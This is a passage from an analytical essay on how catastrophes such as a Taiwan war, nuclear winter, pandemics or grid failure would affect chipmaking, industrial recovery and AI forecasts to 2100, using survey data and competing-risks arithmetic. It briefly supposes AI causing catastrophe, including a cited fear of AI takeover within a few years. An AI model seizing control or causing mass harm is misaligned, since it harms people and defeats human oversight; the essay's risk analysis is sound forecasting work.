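- **Pure materials.** Two Japanese companies make about half of all silicon wafers. Manufacturers grow the silicon in quartz crucibles, and the purest quartz comes mostly from one town in North Carolina.
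- **Stable power.** In 2019 a 13-minute power cut stopped a large memory-chip factory in Japan, which took about a month to return to normal.

Chipmakers cope well with losing a single source of supply. Ukraine supplied about half the neon for chipmaking lasers before Russia invaded in 2022, but factories used their stocks and found other suppliers. Losing many sources at once would be much harder to handle. If 50 essential suppliers each had an independent 95% chance of surviving, the chance that all 50 would survive is only about 8%.

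Advanced chips would probably be among the last products to return after a catastrophe. A lithography machine, which prints circuits onto chips, can be replaced as long as its maker and the maker's suppliers are in business. If they were gone, survivors would need reliable electricity, pure chemicals and precision optics before they could build a new one, and they would need working computers to design the chips. They would also need customers. An advanced factory costs $20 billion or more, and a society struggling to feed itself would not buy the billions of devices that justify the expense.

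Simpler chips could return much sooner, which matters for the computer planning in degree (a). The plan estimated earlier takes about 5 × 10^18 operations. A leading supercomputer from 2008 could do that arithmetic in about an hour and a half, and printing its chips didn't require extreme ultraviolet light.

### Four catastrophes

The effects on technology differ greatly between disasters:

| Catastrophe | What survives | What stops | Estimated time to rebuild |
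|---|---|---|---|
| Regional war over Taiwan | Existing computers, and older chip factories elsewhere | Most production of advanced chips | At least 3 years |
| Nuclear winter | Most buildings and machines outside the bombed countries | Much of the world's farming and trade | 10 to 100 years, on old guesses |
| Severe pandemic | Nearly all machines and buildings | Work that needs scarce specialists | No good estimate |
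| Long loss of electricity | Most equipment, and at first most people | Water and fuel pumps, data centres, factories | Weeks to 2 years for one continent |

The three-year figure for Taiwan comes from the 2021 report, which also put the cost of replacing the island's contract chip factories at $350 billion. Three years now looks optimistic, because TSMC's first Arizona factory took more than four years from announcement to production, even with the company's own engineers available to help.

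Existing AI could keep running for most of that time. At the recent growth rate of 3.3-fold a year, about 70% of the world's AI computing power is less than a year old. If chips last five years, a three-year halt in production would remove only about 9% of that computing power. If growth had been 1.6-fold a year, the loss would be about a third. After five years nearly all the chips would be past their normal life, although owners would surely run old ones for longer in an emergency. A war confined to the area around Taiwan would mainly stop AI from growing, at least for several years.

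Nuclear winter would be far worse, because it would reduce harvests everywhere. In *Nature Food*, Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022) modelled wars that put between 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. Assuming that countries stopped trading food, they estimated that 255 million people would be without food after two years in the smallest case and more than 5 billion in the largest, a war between the United States and Russia. Researchers also dispute the amount of soot. A team at Los Alamos National Laboratory calculated in 2018 that a war between India and Pakistan would send much less of it high enough to last.

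The rebuilding times for nuclear war are guesses by Herman Kahn, who later co-wrote the overconfident list of innovations for 2000. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Kahn supposed that the American economy would need 10 years to recover if 20 million Americans died, 50 years if 80 million died and 100 years if 160 million died. The country then had about 180 million people. Kahn did not have to consider advanced chips. Nearly all of their main producers today are in the northern hemisphere, and many are in countries that a large nuclear war would probably involve.

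A pandemic would leave machines intact but kill people who know how to run them, and Waldinger's results suggest that losing skilled people does more lasting damage than losing equipment. If economic damage had risen in proportion to deaths, a pandemic in 1918 that killed a tenth of humanity would have cut output by nearly 30%. Modern industry is more specialised, so the damage could be greater. Europe's recovery from the Black Death is a more hopeful precedent. The plague killed at least a third of Europeans, and the population took well over a century to recover, but Gutenberg was printing books within about a hundred years.

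The insurer Lloyd's estimated in 2013 that a solar storm like the one in 1859 could leave 20 to 40 million Americans without power for between 16 days and two years. The length of the outage would depend on the supply of spare transformers, which are large, often custom-built and slow to replace. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets grid standards, argued in 2012 that a storm would more probably shut down the grid before it destroyed many transformers, and that power could then return within days. If transformers failed on several continents at once, the factories that make new ones might also lose power.

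### Food without sunlight or electricity

How much technology survives depends largely on whether people, including the engineers who repair power stations, have enough to eat. In *Feeding Everyone No Matter What* (2014), David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce propose foods that need little or no sunlight, such as mushrooms grown on wood and bacteria fed on natural gas. In *Seaweed as a Resilient Food Solution After a Nuclear War* (2024), Jehn and colleagues calculate that seaweed farms in tropical seas could produce the equivalent of 45% of humanity's food needs within 9 to 14 months. People could eat only part of this directly because seaweed contains so much iodine. The rest would go to animal feed and fuel.

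If a catastrophe disabled electricity and industry without blocking sunlight, farmers would lose fertiliser, pesticides and fuel. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf et al., 2024) estimates that yields of the main crops would fall by 35% to 48% once stocks ran out. The remaining harvest might still feed most people if they ate grain that now goes to livestock and found ways to transport it. One possible fuel is gas from burning wood, which powered hundreds of thousands of vehicles in Europe during the Second World War.

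These calculations show that mass starvation is not inevitable, but their results depend on a good deal of cooperation. Seaweed farms need ropes, boats and ports, and a country with spare food must be willing to sell it while its own people are frightened.

### Could survivors rebuild industry?

Optimists point out that even if a disaster went further and ended industry everywhere, survivors would not have to start from nothing. Toby Ord argues in *The Precipice* that ruined cities would contain large amounts of metal already mined and refined. Libraries would hold the principles of chemistry and engineering, and survivors could take working machines apart to see how they were built. They would also know that steam engines and transistors can work, which the first engineers to build them had to discover.

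Pessimists reply that industry began with easily reached coal and oil, much of which people have since burned. Survivors might not have the pumps and drills needed to reach deeper deposits. Wood would be a poor substitute for coal: the historian E. A. Wrigley calculated that by 1850, replacing England's coal with wood would have taken a forest one and a half times the size of the country. William MacAskill thinks recovery is likely, but in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) he treats the depletion of accessible coal as a serious threat to it.

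A shortage of fossil fuels would probably slow recovery more than prevent it. In *Out of the Ashes* (2015), Lewis Dartnell argues that charcoal, hydroelectric dams and simple wind turbines could support a different, slower industrial revolution. Brazil already makes some of its iron with charcoal. Large coal deposits also remain near the surface, for instance in Wyoming and southern Australia, and a much smaller population would need less coal.

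Skills and peace are harder to count on. Books do not contain everything a skilled worker knows, as Fogbank showed, and many modern records are on disks that fail within a decade or two. Survivors might also fight over what was left, perhaps with unused nuclear weapons. Only 21 years separated the two world wars, and German towns paid for armies year after year during the Thirty Years' War.

Much of this debate concerns whether industry would ever return. A recovery that took 300 years would count as a return, but it would not produce an AI-dependent society by 2100. It took 72 years of exceptional growth to get from the first transistor in 1947 to the first phones with chips printed by extreme ultraviolet light in 2019. Survivors could skip many dead ends, but they would have fewer people, less money and no established industry to supply them. After a collapse on this scale, degree (a) might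 return within the century if some industry survived, but degrees (b) and (c) probably would not.

### When a shock speeds technology up

A smaller shock can have the opposite effect. During the Second World War, the American government paid for a huge programme of applied research, including radar and penicillin. Gross and Sampat's *America, Jump-Started* (2023) finds that places which received this money became centres of high-tech business, and that the effects lasted until at least the 1970s. But American factories and universities were intact, and the country could afford the research. Germany also invented a great deal during the war, yet its output per person had fallen by 74% by 1946.

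Shortages can also push governments and companies to build what they previously bought. After chips ran short during the COVID-19 pandemic, the United States set aside $39 billion in 2022 to subsidise domestic chip factories. A war that cut off Taiwan but spared other rich countries would probably prompt far more spending of this kind. A pandemic that made workers scarce would raise wages and give companies a stronger reason to buy robots, provided enough engineers were left to build them.

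## How does catastrophe change the forecast?

Several of the best-known AI forecasts include a condition similar to the designers' "unless a global cataclysm intervenes", but it is in the survey question, where few readers see it. How much the risk of catastrophe should lower a forecast depends on what the forecasters had already excluded.

### Conditions inside the questions

The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues asked respondents when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, assuming that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, had used the same wording in a survey of 170 experts in 2012 and 2013. The median dates were 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance, for machines that only had to do most jobs as well as a typical person. Sandberg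 and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, had earlier asked 35 people at a conference a similar question, "assuming no global catastrophe halts progress". Their median dates for the same three probabilities were 2028, 2050 and 2150.

| Forecast | Condition on the dates | What the dates still allow for |
|---|---|---|
| Conference survey, 2011 | "no global catastrophe halts progress" | Bans, funding cuts, and disasters that only slow research |
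| HLMI, 2012–13 and 2023 | No "major negative disruption" to science | Ordinary setbacks, and perhaps a ban on AI research |
| FAOL, 2023 | None | Everything |
| AGI, expert panel, 2026 | AGI arrives before 2100 | Any delay that ends before 2100 |
| Superhuman AI researcher, November 2026 | "no substantial deliberate slowdown" | Catastrophe and technical failure |

None of the surveys defined a disruption, so one respondent might have excluded any world war or long depression, and another only the collapse of civilisation. The last forecast in the table, by Lifland and colleagues, instead excludes a decision by governments or companies to slow down. They also want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and their dates would no longer apply if that happened.

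People tend to drop the conditions when they repeat the dates. Müller and Bostrom's own abstract gives the dates without the condition. Lifland and colleagues state their condition in the text, but they write in their title that the intelligence explosion "Will Happen in 2027 After All". Many forecasters never state a condition. When Pew Research Center collected experts' expectations for the next 50 years of digital life, Andrew Odlyzko of the University of Minnesota began with "Assuming we avoid giant disasters", but most of the others described the future without such a condition.

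Older surveys also left out respondents who thought high-level machine intelligence might never arrive. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 28 of the 170 respondents answered "never" when asked when there would be a 90% chance of it. The median answer of 2075 excludes them and would be later if they were counted.

Grace and colleagues think respondents' fear of disruption could conceivably explain the 69-year gap between HLMI and FAOL, since only the HLMI question excluded disruption. But disruption probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Respondents gave HLMI about a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 and FAOL about 20%. For disruption alone to account for that difference, it would have to prevent three-fifths of the cases in which HLMI would otherwise arrive by 2050, so respondents would have to think a halt to science before then more likely than not. Their median estimate of the chance of an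 extremely bad long-run outcome from HLMI was only 5%.

### The panel's missing 20%

The 2026 expert panel's forecasts, by contrast, already include the risk of catastrophe. The panel put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80%, allowing for wars, bans, technical failure and anything else that could go wrong. Its forecast of about 40% by 2050 is half of that 80%, so reducing it for catastrophe would count the risk twice.

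The 40% is approximate, because multiplying two medians does not always give the median of the products. Suppose three panellists put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 50%, 80% and 95%, and the chance that it arrives by 2050, if it arrives before 2100, at 50%, 20% and 90% respectively. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the panellists' own forecasts for 2050 are 25%, 16% and 86%, with a median of 25%. The two methods agree exactly if ranking the panellists by either estimate gives the same order. The two rankings are probably similar, since people who think AGI more likely usually also expect it sooner, but the 40% could easily be off by several percentage points.

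The Forecasting Research Institute also asked the panel which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040. Its summary does not list these factors, but the panel's definition and other answers give some idea of what the missing 20% contains.

Part of it comes from the definition, since an AI that governments kept off the market would not count as AGI, however capable it was. In a later round, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of some AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The experts clearly take government action seriously, though restricting one release is much less than a ban.

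Catastrophe can account for only a minority of the 20%. If AI progress is slow, the median expert puts the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2%, and attributes roughly 30% of all such risk to AI, which implies a total risk of about 7%. Even if every such catastrophe prevented an AGI that would otherwise have arrived, this would explain about a third of the 20%. The risk is higher if progress is rapid, but then something at least as capable as AGI would exist by 2030, before most of the danger. The rest of the 20% must come from technical failure, cost, law, or panellists who would not accept that AGI had arrived.

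### A race between technology and catastrophe

A simple competing-risks model can add catastrophe to forecasts that leave it out, such as the HLMI dates. Statisticians use this kind of model when whichever of two events happens first changes or prevents the other, as when a patient might die of something else before a cancer returns. Here the two events are the arrival of the technology and a catastrophe that ends progress.

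The tournament's figures for 2100, 9% from superforecasters and 20% from experts, can serve as rough estimates of that risk. If the danger is the same every year, the hazard rate over the 74 years to 2100 is:

hazard rate = −ln(1 − chance by 2100) / 74

−ln(0.91) / 74 = 0.13% a year

−ln(0.80) / 74 = 0.30% a year

The chance of a catastrophe within 24 years, by 2050, is then 1 − e^(−24 × rate), which gives 3% and 7%.

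The next step needs two example forecasts that assume no catastrophe. In the early forecast, the technology has a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 and an 80% chance by 2100, close to the HLMI forecast. In the late forecast, the chances are 20% and 50%, close to the FAOL forecast, although the FAOL forecast wasn't conditional on avoiding catastrophe. Both assume that the technology is equally likely to arrive in any year up to 2050, and equally likely to arrive in any year between 2050 and 2100.

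There are two things a reader might want to know. One is whether the technology arrives before any catastrophe does. A catastrophe in 2090 makes no difference to a technology that arrived in 2040, so only the years before arrival matter:

chance of arriving first = sum over all years of (chance of arrival that year × chance of no catastrophe before it)

The other is whether the technology is in place in a given year, with no catastrophe so far. Its probability is the forecast for that year multiplied by the chance of reaching that year without a catastrophe. For the early forecast in 2100, that gives 73% with the lower risk (0.8 × 0.91) and 64% with the higher risk (0.8 × 0.8).

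| Forecast | If no catastrophe | Arrives before any catastrophe | In place, with no catastrophe so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, 2050 | 50% | 48% to 49% | 47% to 48% |
| Late, 2050 | 20% | 19% to 20% | 19% |
| Early, 2100 | 80% | 74% to 77% | 64% to 73% |
| Late, 2100 | 50% | 45% to 48% | 40% to 46% |

Accounting for the risk of catastrophe lowers either forecast for 2050 by at most about 3.5 percentage points, while the two forecasts differ by 30 points. The early forecast rises by about two points a year until 2050, so the reduction equals less than two years of that rise. Most of the effort to improve a forecast for 2050 is therefore better spent on estimating when the technology will arrive.

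Catastrophe matters much more by 2100. The higher risk would lower the early forecast by 16 percentage points, to 64%, a drop equal to about half the gap between the two forecasts. With no risk of catastrophe, the early forecast would reach 64% by about 2073.

Catastrophe risk barely changes the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. At these rates, the risk over one year is between 0.1% and 0.3%, far less than the forecasters' uncertainty.

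### If the catastrophe only causes a delay

A catastrophe need not end progress for good. A 30-year setback is plausible, since old guesses for rebuilding after a nuclear winter range from 10 to 100 years. We therefore assume that a catastrophe would delay the technology by 30 years if it came before the technology was ready, or put it out of use for 30 years if it came afterwards. We ignore the small chance of a second catastrophe.

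For 2050 nothing changes, because any catastrophe from now on would keep the technology out of reach until after that date. For 2100 the difference is large:

| Chance that the technology is in place in 2100 | If no catastrophe | If catastrophe ends progress | If catastrophe costs 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early forecast | 80% | 64% to 73% | 72% to 76% |
| Late forecast | 50% | 40% to 46% | 44% to 47% |

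If survivors could rebuild within a few decades, the largest correction to the early forecast would fall from 16 percentage points to about 8. Most of the remaining correction comes from catastrophes after 2070, which would leave too little time to recover by 2100. Whether survivors could rebuild that quickly therefore matters about as much as whether the risk of catastrophe is 9% or 20%.

Smaller disruptions can matter as much as a global catastrophe if they are likely enough. A three-year delay would lower the early forecast for 2050 by about six points, because that forecast rises by about two points a year. If a war over Taiwan had a 25% chance of causing that delay, the expected reduction would be about 1.5 points, the same as the reduction from the superforecasters' estimate of the risk of a catastrophe that ends progress. Delays of this length hardly affect a forecast for 2100.

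### When AI is itself the danger

The model treats technology and catastrophe as independent, which is wrong if AI can cause a catastrophe. The panel put the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 15% with rapid AI progress, about twice the 7% that its answers imply for slow progress.

Early arrival of the technology then also comes with a higher risk of catastrophe. Suppose rapid progress has a 50% chance, and the risk of catastrophe is 15% with it and 7% without it, or 11% overall. Treating rapid progress and catastrophe as independent gives a 0.5 × 0.89, or 44.5%, chance of rapid progress without a catastrophe. Using the 15% risk instead gives 0.5 × 0.85, or 42.5%. The two-point difference is small, but it is larger for someone who thinks AI is more dangerous. If they put the risk under rapid progress at 40%, the same two calculations give 38% and 30%.

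A catastrophe caused by highly capable AI would also come after that AI was invented, so it could destroy the society that was supposed to depend on the AI but not prevent the invention. This risk therefore belongs in the last column of the first table above. The column for arriving first should not include it but does, so its estimates are a little too pessimistic. Less capable AI could still do harm before then, for example by helping someone design a pathogen.

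AI could also make other catastrophes less likely, perhaps by spotting a new virus early or speeding up a vaccine. The experts on the panel don't seem to expect much of this. Subtracting their median estimate of AI risk from their median for total risk leaves about 5% for all other causes, whether progress is slow or rapid. Subtracting medians is crude, but if the experts expected AI to remove most of the other dangers, the remainder should be clearly lower under rapid progress.

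### Danger in the years of transition

Assuming a constant hazard rate is another simplification. The panel's figures for a catastrophe caused by AI under rapid progress, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100, correspond to an annual risk of about 0.2% until 2050 and half that afterwards. A constant rate that also reached 10% by 2100 would give only 3.4% by 2050.

People who fear an AI takeover within a few years, as Paul Christiano does, would put far more of the risk near the start of the period. If the experts' whole 20% risk fell before 2050, the early forecast for that year would drop from 50% to 40%, instead of to 47%. The forecast for 2100 would still be 64%, since the total risk is the same. A society that reached 2050 intact could then expect a safer half-century than the constant rate implies.

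### A deliberate pause

Governments or companies could also stop AI development on purpose, even if engineers were able to continue. A lasting pause would prevent the technology from being developed as surely as a catastrophe would. The surveys' clauses about disruption and global catastrophe fit this case badly, because a pause would not require any damage or deaths.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes such a pause. The agreement would halt dangerous advances in AI until development could proceed safely, while people kept using the AI they already had. A society could still plan production by computer and automate whatever today's models can handle. Degree (c), in which machines do nearly all work, and the harder parts of degree (b) would probably have to wait.

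A panel from the Swift Centre, a forecasting group, has now estimated the chance of shorter pauses, as Oscar reports in *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*. "TED-AI" is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. The panel estimated a 19% chance that deliberate pacing, whether voluntary or imposed by governments, will delay it by at least a year. Adding the panel's full forecast to the AI Futures Project's dates makes the median date seven to nine months later.

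That matters a great deal to someone planning for 2028 but very little to someone planning for 2050. A long pause could affect the 2050 forecast more. If, for illustration, there were a 10% chance that one began before the technology arrived and lasted beyond 2050, the early forecast would fall from 50% to 45%, a larger drop than the experts' 7% risk of catastrophe would cause. The Swift forecasters disagreed widely about how long a pause could last. Their estimates of the chance that a one-year delay would stretch to two ranged from 17% to 80%, largely because they had different views on how fast China would catch up and whether it would join a deal.

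Pauses are also linked to both the dates and the dangers. Four of the forecasters gave a 25% to 30% chance that the American government would impose a delay of at least a month, and four gave 55% to 70%. The lower group tended to expect capable AI sooner, which would leave less time to pass a law. Because slower progress gives governments longer to act, pauses are likely to delay late arrivals further, which widens the range of dates as well as moving the middle.

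A disaster could also cause a pause. Oscar notes that slowing the whole industry may need government action, which would be more likely after a catastrophe caused by AI. The 2026 panel gave even odds that the first AI-caused disaster with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, if one ever happens, would come by 2035. A disaster of that size might be enough to lead to laws that stop AI, even if every chip factory was still running.

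Because of this link between danger and caution, multiplying the average risk of catastrophe by the chance of no pause overstates the total risk. Suppose AI is equally likely to be dangerous, with a 20% risk of catastrophe, or fairly safe, with a 2% risk, so the average risk is 11%. Suppose also that dangerous AI gives enough warning to bring about a pause half the time, that safe AI never does, and that a pause removes the danger. There is then a 75% chance of no pause, and multiplying this by the average risk gives about 8%. The true risk is 6%, because pauses happen only when AI is dangerous. Real pauses would be less effective and some warnings would come too late, so the gap would be smaller.

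### The anthropic shadow

All these calculations depend on estimates of how likely catastrophe is, and some philosophers think that history makes such estimates too low. Nobody can find a past human extinction in the historical record, because there would be no one left to look. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that people who estimate risks from past frequencies will systematically underestimate the disasters that destroy observers, such as huge asteroid impacts, the largest volcanic eruptions and nearby exploding stars. ("Anthropic" here means "to do with human observers" and has no connection with the AI company.)

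*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) illustrates the effect with the asteroid that struck 65 million years ago, which was 10 to 20 kilometres wide. Only a small range of sizes at that moment could have led to modern humans, so the crater that people find today is hardly a random sample of what might have hit the Earth. The paper uses a toy model to show how this misleads survivors. If a catastrophe has probability P, and observers exist afterwards with probability Q, then the share of surviving observers who find it in their past is:

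P × Q / (1 − P + P × Q)

If 100 planets each had a 50% chance of an impact that only one planet in ten survives, about 50 would escape the impact and 5 would survive it. Observers would remain on 55 planets, and only 5 of those, or 9%, would have an impact in their records. Observers who took their own planet's record at face value would on average estimate the risk at 9%, when it was really 50%.

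Thomas, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, rejects the claim that this biases estimates of risk. One reason for doubt is that survival is itself evidence. *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* takes up the popular version of the argument, which holds that nobody can learn anything from humanity's survival of the Cold War, since only survivors can discuss it. But suppose there were two equally plausible views beforehand, one giving the Cold War a 99% chance of ending in extinction and the other 10%. Survival had a 1% chance on the first view and a 90% chance on the second. After surviving, the probability of the first view is:

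0.01 / (0.01 + 0.90) = 1.1%

The fact that only survivors can do this calculation does not make their survival equally likely on both views. The "SSA" in the title is the self-sampling assumption, a rule that people should reason as if they were picked at random from all the observers who ever live. Defenders of the shadow often rely on such reasoning, but the post argues that even this rule does not support them.

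The reply is strongest for dangers like the Cold War, because people were already alive and could have been killed. It is less clear how the reply applies to an asteroid that might have prevented humans from evolving. There would never have been anyone to count on a planet where that happened, and philosophers disagree about how such empty worlds should affect the odds.

The dispute makes little difference to the forecasts for 2050 and 2100. The shadow affects only estimates of disasters that leave no observers, and a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would leave more than seven billion. Q is then close to 1, so the formula gives almost exactly P, with hardly any bias. The shadow could matter for natural extinction, but the estimated risk of that is very small. If survivors had underestimated it tenfold, the probable upper limit for the risk by 2100 would rise from 0.09% to about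 0.9%, lowering either forecast for that year by less than one percentage point.
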